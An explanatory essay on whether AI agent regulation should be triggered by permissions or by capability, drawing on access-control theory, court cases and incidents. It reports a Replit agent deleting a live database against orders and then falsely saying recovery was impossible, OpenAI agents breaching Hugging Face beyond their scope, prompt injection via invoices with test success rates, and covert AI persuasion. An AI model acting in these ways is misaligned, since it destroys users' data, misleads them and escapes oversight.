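Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards for high-risk systems to address agents explicitly. When they wrote, these standards had been delayed until late 2026, and the duties the standards support had not yet taken effect. A standard on oversight could include something like the model duties without any change to the Act, but it would cover only high-risk uses.

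| Text | Binding? | Role of permissions |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | yes | access to an exchange is the trigger |
| EU Payment Services Directive | yes, through national law | starting a payment is the trigger |
| Singapore's framework | no | central to its advice |
| China's opinions on agents | policy, with mandatory standards planned | agents must stay within what the user authorised |
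| EU AI Act | yes | not a trigger; most duties depend on the use or the model |

The binding texts that use permissions as triggers were written for brokers and banks, so Tsipursky is right that regulators can write such duties. But no major government in the table has yet written them for AI agents in general. The texts written for agents either aren't binding or use other triggers.

### Two deleted systems

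In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

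The database duty would have covered this agent, because the records included personal data. Lemkin's order to stop was an instruction in a prompt, and the agent's account could still delete everything. Under the model duty, the breach would have begun on the day the agent got access to live data without a current approval for changes. The code duty would have applied too, because the agent was running commands where it could reach a live system. Masad's remedy is close to what both duties require. The required separate backup would also have made the agent's false statement about recovery much less alarming.

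The second incident is more disputed. Gardhouse and Oueslati write that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. In February 2026, after the Financial Times reported the incident, Amazon said that the interruption affected one service, a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending, in a single region. It blamed user error, saying that an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual command. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, and that the company had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

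Amazon's explanation is a reasonable defence of its AI, but under the model duties it would come close to proving a breach. The code duty prohibits an agent from running commands where it has keys to a live system, and an overly broad role counts as such a key. A regulator wouldn't need to establish whether the engineer or the agent was more to blame, or how many customers noticed, though those facts might affect the size of the fine.

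The duty would have been less useful if Amazon had deliberately given Kiro permission to rebuild that environment. The company could then have had a valid approval on file when the agent deleted the environment. The code duty therefore also requires a person to approve each release to a live system. Amazon's new peer review resembles the second check that Knight's technician didn't have. This review only helps if the reviewer understands the change and has time to review it, and people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

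Neither incident would have triggered a law based on "human-level" ability. Both were failures of access control, and both companies responded by tightening access. This is good evidence that permission rules can prevent accidents of this kind, but much weaker evidence that they would stop an agent that is actively looking for a way around its limits.

### The cost to harmless uses

Critics can object that permission triggers cover far too much, because most coding assistants run code and a student's homework project may have a database. In *Shaping Global Governance of AI Agents*, Landry Signé and Krala Yee Amezaga of the Brookings Institution raise a related concern, which Huxiu's *从管模型到管行为* (2026) summarises. If a person has to confirm every step, an agent loses its speed advantage, but if a company authorises only the general goal, the agent may pursue it in an unexpected way.

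Brokers made a similar complaint about the market access rule, and some commenters thought it should cover only naked access because a broker's own trading and ordinary customer orders were less risky. The SEC refused because a faulty order is a risk whoever sends it. It added that careful firms already had most of the required controls and would pay little extra. Knight's accident supports that decision, because it began with ordinary customer orders that passed through the firm's own router, which a rule limited to naked access would not have covered.

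The SEC's rule excuses brokers from most of the controls when they are only forwarding orders from one exchange to another to get customers a better price, because another broker has already checked those orders. They still have to block orders that are obviously wrong or duplicated. A law on agents could similarly exempt databases that contain only public or invented data. It could also treat a coding assistant as compliant if the supplier has locked it into a closed environment, so that the student using it would not have to do anything.

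For other businesses, the time spent on approvals depends mostly on where they set the cap. If the invoice agent makes 1,000 refunds a month and 3% are above a cap of 500 euros, someone has to approve 30 payments, which takes an hour a month at two minutes each. If the cap were 50 euros and 60% of refunds were above it, approvals would take 20 hours. Dayos keeps people involved in 40% of its help-desk requests and still says that the agent saves it $121,000 a year in software licences. That is one company's account of its own product, but it suggests that a business can use tiers and still save money.

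A small shop might still find the record-keeping hard, because the evidence is spread across several suppliers. The cheapest solution is for the platform that supplies the agent to keep the permission history and logs for all its customers in a standard form.

### Who bears the duty

The SEC could have placed the duty on the exchange, the customer who sends the order or the broker that provides the access. Some commenters preferred the exchange because it could apply the same checks to everyone. The SEC chose the broker, which was already legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, and required it to have direct and exclusive control over the checks. A broker can assign specific checks to a customer only if that customer is also a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out.

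By the same reasoning, the duties for agents should usually fall on the business that deploys the agent, because it grants the permissions, which the model's developer can't see. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) points out that many of an organisation's agents may share one model and its weaknesses, and recommends authorising and monitoring each agent separately. Only the deploying business, or a supplier acting for it, can do that.

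Lemkin's case is an exception. He was the deployer, but he was using Replit so that he wouldn't have to set up databases himself, and Replit decided how its agent connected to live data. A law that fined him for the deletion would punish the victim. It would be fairer to make the platform responsible for a product's default settings and the customer responsible for any they deliberately loosen. If a platform doesn't let customers see or change a permission, it should remain fully responsible for that permission.

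When the duty is split like this, each party may assume the other has done the check, as some brokers did with customers who used naked access. IMDA recommends that companies set out each party's obligations in their contracts. A statute could go further and make the deployer responsible for anything the contract doesn't clearly assign. That would give a large company a strong reason to read the contract, but a furniture shop probably still wouldn't, so consumer-style protection would suit small businesses better. For them, the law could hold the platform responsible unless the platform can show that the customer turned off a safeguard after a clear warning.

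## Where "it either can or cannot" breaks down

Tsipursky's third premise is that a system either holds a permission or doesn't. This is close to true of the invoice agent's right to read the customer database, because the database software either returns the record or refuses. It is much less true of the right to run code, which Tsipursky lists with database access and payments as if they were alike.

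### Permission to run code

The access matrix uses one word, "execute", to describe what the invoice agent may do in its closed environment. That permission lets the agent run a ten-line program that adds up a column of invoices, but also one that deletes every file it can reach, or one that finds a key an engineer left in a settings file and uses it to send money. What the agent can do with the permission depends on the files, network connections and keys in the environment, so an inspector learns very little from knowing only that an agent can run code.

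Users can try to narrow the permission by listing the commands they allow, but such a list can still allow nearly everything. Claude Code, for example, lets users write rules for commands that it may run without asking. A rule that allows anything beginning with "python" is almost as broad as one that allows every command, because a Python program can start almost any other program on the machine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule this broad, including 5% who allowed any command outright and another 43% whose rules for Python or similar languages were "essentially equivalent in practice".

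The model duty on code execution avoids some of this trouble, because a breach depends on what the environment contains, such as a live key or an unlisted connection. A statute could go further and presume that any agent able to run code holds every permission of the account it runs under. This would be hard on a student whose coding assistant runs on a laptop with a saved banking password. But the assistant might well be able to reach the bank, and the student could avoid the presumption's effect by running the assistant in a closed environment.

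### The confused deputy

Even an exact list of permissions can mislead when a program acts on someone else's instructions. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could use its compiler, which translated source code into a form the computer could run, and could name a file to receive debugging notes. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record which features people used, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the directory that held those statistics.

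Tymshare kept its billing file in the same directory. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging notes. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

The customer never had permission to write to the billing file, and an inspector checking the access matrix would have found the customer's cell for that file empty. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it carried authority from both the customer and Tymshare and could not keep the two separate.

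Tymshare couldn't sensibly fix this with a list of forbidden file names, because the list would have needed updating whenever someone added a sensitive file, and some users had good reasons to send output to that directory. The company then let the compiler declare whose authority it was using for each request, but some of its applications needed more than two authorities. Hardy's solution used unforgeable tokens that identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a token for the file that should receive the notes, and couldn't direct anything to the billing file without a token for it.

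AI agents that read text from strangers have the same problem. Suppose a customer sends an invoice containing an instruction to pay the refund into a different account. The customer can't start a payment from the company's account, but the agent can. Engineers call this attack prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because it doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data.

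Hardy's solution would help with refunds. The payment program could require a token that allows money to go only to the card used for the original payment, so text in an invoice could not redirect the refund. The solution would help less when the agent has to choose the payee itself, such as when paying a new supplier.

How easily a stranger can misuse an agent also depends on the model. Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, on agents with the same browser tools. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with Anthropic's automatic checks. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's own automatic checks and 19.03% with full access. A list of the agents' tools would not have revealed these differences. OpenAI has since updated its checks. The result for Claude is less certain than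 720 attempts suggest, because ten runs of one scenario will tend to end the same way. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent trials, the true success rate could still be about 4%.

### Whether a right can spread

Permissions can change, so a regulator may also want to know whether the invoice agent could ever gain the right to alter the database. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no procedure can answer this kind of question for every system.

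Their model combines an access matrix with a fixed list of commands for changing it. Each command checks that certain cells contain certain rights and then makes a few changes. It can add or remove a right, or create or destroy a program or file. For example, a command might let a file's owner give anyone else the right to read it. A system is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can ever put that right into a cell that lacked it. People checking whether a system is safe usually leave trusted administrators out of the matrix, since administrators can obviously hand out rights.

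The proof turns an access matrix into a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer. The machine has an endless tape divided into cells, each containing a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol, a table specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

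To build such a machine out of permissions, Harrison and colleagues use one program for each tape cell:

- Each program holds the right "own" over the next program, which puts the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell is a right that the program holds over itself.
- The program under the head also holds a right over itself named after the machine's current state.
- The last program holds a right called "end".

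Suppose the tape reads A, B, C, D, and the head is on the second cell in state *q*. The matrix looks like this:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | A | own | | |
| Program 2 | | B, *q* | own | |
| Program 3 | | | C | own |
| Program 4 | | | | D, end |

Suppose the machine's rule for reading B in state *q* is to write E, move left and enter state *p*. The matching command applies when one program owns another that holds both *q* and B. It replaces the owned program's *q* and B with E and gives *p* to the owner. Program 1 now holds A and *p* over itself, and Program 2 holds E, which matches the tape.

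Every line of the machine's table becomes a command like this one. If the head moves past the last cell in use, another command creates a new program to serve as the next cell. At most one command can apply at any moment, so the changes to the matrix match the machine's steps.

The right named after the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. No procedure can determine, for every system, whether a given right can leak, because it would also have to determine, for every Turing machine, whether the machine reaches its final state, and no procedure can do that.

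Despite the theorem, it is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe, and many real systems are simple enough for such a proof. But a regulator can't avoid the problem just by requiring everyone to use the same commands. Harrison and colleagues point out that some fixed lists of commands can simulate any Turing machine, depending on the starting matrix. Banning commands that take rights away isn't enough either. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, Harrison and Ruzzo proved in 1978 that safety remains undecidable without those commands.

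### Systems that an inspector can check

A procedure does exist for systems in which every command makes only one change. If such a system can leak, a leak must be reachable within a number of steps that depends on the size of the matrix, so a computer can search for it. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrects an error in the original analysis of how hard this search is. Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes, and Harrison and colleagues admit that one-change systems are "not terribly realistic".

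A regulator could instead forbid commands that create new programs or files. The matrix would then have a finite number of possible states, which a computer could in principle check one by one. But even the invoice agent's small matrix, with four rows, three columns and five kinds of right, has 60 possible entries and therefore 2^60, or about 10^18, possible states. Better methods can avoid checking most of these in many cases, but Harrison and colleagues proved that the general problem is so hard that the worst cases probably take exponential time.

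In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder found a much more practical system, now called the take-grant model. The time needed to check it grows only in proportion to its size, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. Its rules for passing on rights are fixed. A program with the right "take" over another program can copy any right the other holds. A program with the right "grant" over another can pass any of its own rights to the other. Programs can also create new programs and give up rights.

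Suppose the invoice agent can take rights from a script that installs updates, and the script can take rights from the database administrator's account. The agent can copy the script's right to take from the administrator, then use it to copy the administrator's right to write to the database. The agent's row doesn't include the right to write, but the agent can get it in these two steps.

To check for such routes, an inspector draws a line between any two parties if one can take rights from the other or grant rights to it. If every party can act on its own, the agent could gain a right whenever a chain of lines connects it to a party that holds that right. The direction of each line doesn't matter, because two cooperating programs can create another program and use it to pass rights the other way. A computer can follow these chains quickly, even in a company with many thousands of accounts.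 The rules are more complicated when some parties are files, which can't act, but the check is still fast.

Like Miller's method of following permissions, this check will flag some harmless routes, such as one through an administrator who would never agree. A company would probably find this annoying, but it could usually remove such a route by revoking an unnecessary right.

Other restrictions could suit companies whose agents start more agents. Ravi Sandhu gave every program a fixed type and showed that a procedure can always answer the question if commands only add rights and no program can create another of its own type, even through intermediaries. A company could follow this pattern by letting a managing agent start helpers but not letting the helpers start managers.

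Harrison and colleagues compare their theorem with a similar result about programming languages. No procedure can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, so designers mostly use grammars that pass a known test. A grammar that fails the test might still be unambiguous, but designers don't have to use it.

A regulator could do the same with permissions. A company that wanted its agents to pass on rights would have to describe the rules in a form that a known procedure can check, run the check whenever it changed the rules, and keep the results. If the check found a route to a regulated permission, or the company couldn't describe its rules in a suitable form, the law would treat the agent as already holding that permission. Uncertainty would then count against companies that want complicated systems. Most companies could avoid this by not letting agents change permissions at all,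 as Dayos does with its help-desk agent. The check would cover only the written rules, though, so it wouldn't find a route through a software fault.

### Valid credentials and a forbidden purpose

American judges have also tried to treat access to computers as a yes-or-no question. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court heard the case of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant. An acquaintance who was secretly working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database. He ran the search with his own valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

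The Court reversed the conviction 6–3. It held that people exceed their access only when they obtain information from a part of the computer closed to them, such as a particular folder or database. Under this "gates-up-or-down" test, a person "either can or cannot" access the system or an area within it. Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* calls the decision the Court's first serious look at the statute.

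The Court's reasons support Tsipursky's preference for permissions. The government had wanted access to depend on the circumstances, including the user's purpose. On that reading, an employee who sent a personal e-mail from a work computer could be committing a crime, depending on how the employer had worded its policy. The gate test avoids this, but it doesn't take purpose into account. An invoice agent with permission to read the customer database would pass the test even if it used the data to compile a list of home addresses for a burglar. Huxiu describes a less obvious case, in which an agent with permission to look up customers combines the data to infer something it should not disclose.

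The Court also declined, in a footnote, to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether a contract or written policy can count too. Schneier (2021) calls the footnote confusing in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*. If a written policy is enough, then whether an agent may enter a system depends partly on how a court interprets that policy.

### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

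The police department in Van Buren's case both employed him and set the rules for his searches. On the web, an account's user and the company that runs the website may disagree about whether access is allowed. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a user's account. The users agree to this, but Amazon has told Perplexity to stop and has sued.

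On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the judge found access by Perplexity's assistant unauthorised even if the user had permitted it. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on August 4, in what Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the first federal appeals ruling on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents.

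The appeals judges found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all, as McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They regarded its assistant as "a tool, not a person", so the users had accessed Amazon through their own computers. The judges didn't rule that a user's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. But they limited the ruling to this statute and the evidence before them, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

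Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the appeals court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then amended its complaint. It alleges that what Perplexity told the appeals court was inconsistent with Perplexity's servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If those servers, rather than users' computers, contact Amazon, the court's August 4 reasoning might not apply.

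The case is ongoing. On December 1, a judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). At a November hearing, the judge had indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim would avoid the obstacle the appeals court found, because employees are people, not tools.

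In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a company that helps its users enough will at some point become the legally relevant actor, but that nobody yet knows where that point is. Everyone in the case could agree on which pages the assistant can open and still disagree about whether it has permission to open them.

A safety law can avoid most of this if its trigger is what an agent's account can technically do, regardless of who agreed to it. The three model duties already work this way. A law that required agents to act only "with authorisation" would have to specify whose authorisation. China's opinions on agents, for example, refer to what the user has authorised, and on that test alone Amazon's refusal would not count.

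It may also be unclear what a user has agreed to. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed on November 27 by two Californians. They allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the full address of every page they visited after they switched off its access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the claims, and Perplexity had not filed a response by November 30. If the allegations are true, an inspector who checked only the switch would have wrongly recorded that Comet lacked this access, which is another reason to test permissions directly.

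### Approvals that nobody reads

The model duties require a named person to approve some actions. A log can prove that this person clicked "approve", but not that they read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Users could approve that many even if they read every request, since most are probably safe. But they reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to be more careful when a decision looks important. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

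To measure how many dangerous requests people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in a test environment. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

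Anthropic used the study to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had none of their own code or money at stake. An accountant who could lose their job over a bad payment would probably read more carefully. Even so, 13.6% is so low that approval could be three times as effective in a real office and still miss most dangerous requests.

The decline over a session is a good reason to ask for fewer approvals. Lowering the invoice agent's cap to a seemingly safer 50 euros would give the person who approves refunds twenty times as many to read, and they might check the large ones less carefully. A law could also require companies to insert invented bad requests and record how many their staff catch, so that the inspector has a measured catch rate as well as a list of clicks. Airports test their security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

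Anthropic instead gave most of the job to software. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans have by default used an automatic check that blocks actions it judges to be irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The check caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

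These results favour the automatic check, but relying on it makes permissions less like yes-or-no facts. A payment cap works every time, while a check that catches 89% of dangerous commands lets through about one in nine. If an agent tried one such command in each of ten separate sessions, and the check's errors were independent, the chance that at least one command got through would be about 69%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A statute should therefore give companies some credit for such a check but still treat the agent as holding the permission.

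### What people would still argue about

Permissions are vaguer than Tsipursky's premise suggests, but disputes about them are mostly easier to settle than disputes about "human-level". Two people can agree on all of a model's test scores and still disagree about whether it is human-level because they have different people and tasks in mind, and more testing won't resolve that. If inspectors disagree about whether an environment contains a live key, they can check the environment. If they disagree about whether the agent could gain the right to alter the database, they can run the take-grant check, provided the company's system fits the take-grant model.

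Amazon and Perplexity's argument about whose permission counts is harder to settle because it is about what a law means, and in that respect it is more like an argument about what "human-level" means. But Congress could settle it for all shopping agents at once by specifying whether a website's refusal overrides a user's consent. Nobody would then need to make a new finding for each model.

Disputes about permissions are most difficult when the answer depends on how well a model performs. Examples include whether an agent will obey an instruction hidden in an invoice and whether an automatic check will recognise a dangerous command. These questions do not require a human baseline, which removes one large source of argument, but the other problems of testing a capability threshold remain.

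## Harms that permission rules miss, and rules that use both tests

Even if everyone can define and check a permission, restricting it prevents a harm only if the software needs that permission to cause the harm. This is the sixth premise, which Tsipursky left unstated. It held in the accidents at Knight, Replit and Amazon, where software did damage with access that somebody had given it. It is much weaker for a model that only produces text.

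A legislature choosing a trigger for AI law has to consider chatbots with no tools, though Tsipursky could fairly reply that he was writing about agents and that such chatbots aren't agents.

### Persuasion

A chatbot with no tools has an empty row in the access matrix, but it may be able to get people to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

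| Human persuaders | How many | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The AI still led by 4.1 points after 43 of the debaters had spent eight hours practising against it and studying what it would have said in their place. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

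In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The participants moved the money themselves and the AI had no permission to start a payment, so a duty attached to payments would not have applied to it.

These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

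Persuasion also depends on people staying for the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

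Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency can buy the technology. This is decent evidence about open campaigning but weaker evidence about covert operations, which their organisers try to hide. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks turning the ability into real influence may be hard.

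An AI system can cause harm through text alone, but its permissions still affect how much. A chatbot that can only answer the person who opened it reaches far fewer people than an agent that can message strangers. Tsipursky's permission receipt already lists whom an agent can contact, and a law could use unsolicited contact as a trigger.

In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg suggests another remedy, limiting models to human speed and message length. This would be tolerable in a fundraising chat but would frustrate someone who wants help with a tax form, so the law would have to define persuasion and apply the limit only there. Labelling messages as AI-generated might help less than expected, because studies haven't found that it makes them less persuasive.

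### The cryptography findings

A mathematical result can be dangerous as soon as one attacker reads it, whereas persuasion needs an audience. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had discovered flaws in the mathematics of cryptographic methods now used to secure the internet, while testing unreleased models. The flaws do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

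The companies told the US government first. Constantin (2026) links the findings to a warning the National Security Agency gave earlier that week, in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now plan to do so by mid-2027.

They are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders don't know what tools the models had. Those details would make little difference to the three model duties. A model could do this kind of work in a closed environment with no live keys, customer data or money, and its owner would be complying with all three. The danger would come from the answer, which an employee could carry out of the building on a sheet of paper. A company can withdraw a model's permissions in seconds, but that wouldn't stop people from using a method of attack that has already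 spread.

A finding of this kind could also let a model get around its permission limits. Database software on a network often identifies the program making a request by its cryptographic key. A model that worked out how to forge these keys would in effect hold every permission they protect, including those the matrix didn't grant it. The companies have not named the algorithms, so it isn't publicly known whether their findings go that far.

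Anthropic and OpenAI responded much as a capability rule would have required. They already test models' cryptographic ability before release. After the discoveries, they restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks. A statute could require these steps for any model that can find serious weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

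That test would be harder to write than the one with a sealed company network, because evaluators who build the network can make sure there is a way in. Nobody knows beforehand whether a trusted cipher has a flaw, so if a model finds none, evaluators can't tell whether the model is weak or the cipher is strong. They could plant flaws in invented ciphers, or use real flaws that researchers discovered after the model's training data ended, but success on these would be only indirect evidence that the model could break ciphers in use.

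The joint statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, the law should govern how companies secure and report such findings without restricting the research itself.

### Danger inside a laboratory

Neither company had released the models it was testing, so a permission law that covered only businesses deploying agents for customers would not have applied to them. Congress could fix part of this by counting a laboratory's internal use as deployment, as the Sanders-Casar ban does. Internal agents have accounts and keys like any others, and the same spending caps and closed environments could apply to them.

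A model in a laboratory is dangerous even when nobody is running it, because a thief who copied the weights could connect them to anything. None of the laboratory's restrictions would apply to the copy. A duty to protect the weights therefore needs a trigger other than permissions, such as what the model can do or how much its developer spends on research.

### Published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, as the Chinese AI company Moonshot did with Kimi K2. Anyone with enough computing power can now run Kimi K2 and set its permissions. A furniture shop that ran it would have the same duties as any other business with an agent. A criminal gang would have those duties too, but it wouldn't keep logs for inspectors, and Moonshot can't see what the gang has connected the model to or revoke that access.

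Before publishing a model, a developer could limit what it can do, for example by leaving material on cyberattacks out of its training data. The model would then be less useful for hacking to anyone who downloads it, including criminals.

But people who download a model can train it further. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* describes an experiment in which chatbots given extra training in persuasion were up to 51% more convincing than those without it. That result is about persuasion, but a skilled attacker could similarly try to teach a model the material its developer left out.

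Whether a developer has published a model's weights is an unusually public yes-or-no fact, so publication would make a clear trigger. But a rule based on publication alone would put the same duties on a student's tiny translation model as on Kimi. The law would also need a capability test to pick out the dangerous models, and the test would have to come before publication, because nobody can recall the copies.

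### Access that nobody granted

Tsipursky's article in Common Dreams responds to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face's systems, outside their assigned scope. He offers the incident in support of permission rules, but a rule about granted permissions would not have described what those agents could reach. The incident is therefore also strong evidence against his sixth premise.

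He can answer that he asked for more than a list of permissions. His rules for powerful agents include isolated environments, limited credentials and reliable shutdown, which all help keep an agent within its limits. But whether a closed environment holds depends partly on the agent inside it. The payment software will reject a request for 501 euros whichever model sends it, whereas a test of whether an agent can escape a closed environment could come out differently for every model. Such a test also has the same elicitation problems as any other test of ability.

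According to Axios, Sanders wants to ban "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". Supporters of a ban argue that the gap between what models are permitted to do and what they can actually do will widen as they improve. This argument is plausible because people write the software that enforces permissions, and they make mistakes. A more capable model would find more of those mistakes, and might be better at persuading staff to help it.

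Limits on access still reduce harm from the systems that exist now. Suppose three barriers stand between an agent and a payroll system, and a current model gets past each one on one attempt in ten. If the barriers fail independently, the model gets past all three once in a thousand attempts. Without them, it would get in every time. A stronger model that beat each barrier half the time would get through once in eight attempts, and would have about a 93% chance of getting in at least once in 20 attempts.

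Both sides can use this arithmetic. The barriers prevent almost all the harm from a single attempt by the current model, but very little of the harm from a persistent attack by the stronger one. If a thousand copies of the current model each tried once, the chance that at least one got in would be about 63%. Real barriers also tend to share weaknesses, such as the same careless administrator, so the true risks are higher. Someone who expects the stronger model soon has good reason to want a limit on capability as well. Tsipursky doesn't disagree, but he argues that Congress can restrict present powers without waiting for that debate to end.

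A regulator also has to hear about unauthorised access before it can respond. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that companies in the United States disclose such incidents voluntarily. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the July breach, but it set the terms and limited the investigation to one week of events. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, wants reporting to be mandatory. He is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. These bipartisan bills would provide for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

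Tsipursky would require companies to report incidents within a fixed period, as in aviation. An event would trigger this duty, such as an agent entering a system that nobody had given it access to. The rule would not need a human baseline or a complete list of permissions. Reporting would do little for the first victim, but other companies could learn what to fix.

### The same permissions with a stronger model

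An agent's effective authority can also grow without a break-in. For example, the supplier might replace the invoice agent's model with a better one. The agent's permissions would stay the same, and so would its daily limit on direct payments, which the payment software enforces.

The agent can also send requests to the accounts clerk, who can pay up to 5,000 euros per request. Suppose a fraudster tricks the agent into sending the clerk 20 false refund requests of 3,000 euros each. If the old model's explanations convince the clerk 1% of the time, the expected loss is 600 euros. The new model has the same access matrix, but if its explanations convince the clerk 10% of the time, the expected loss is 6,000 euros.

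Those percentages are invented, but models do differ in this ability. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, a ranking that a list of permissions would not predict.

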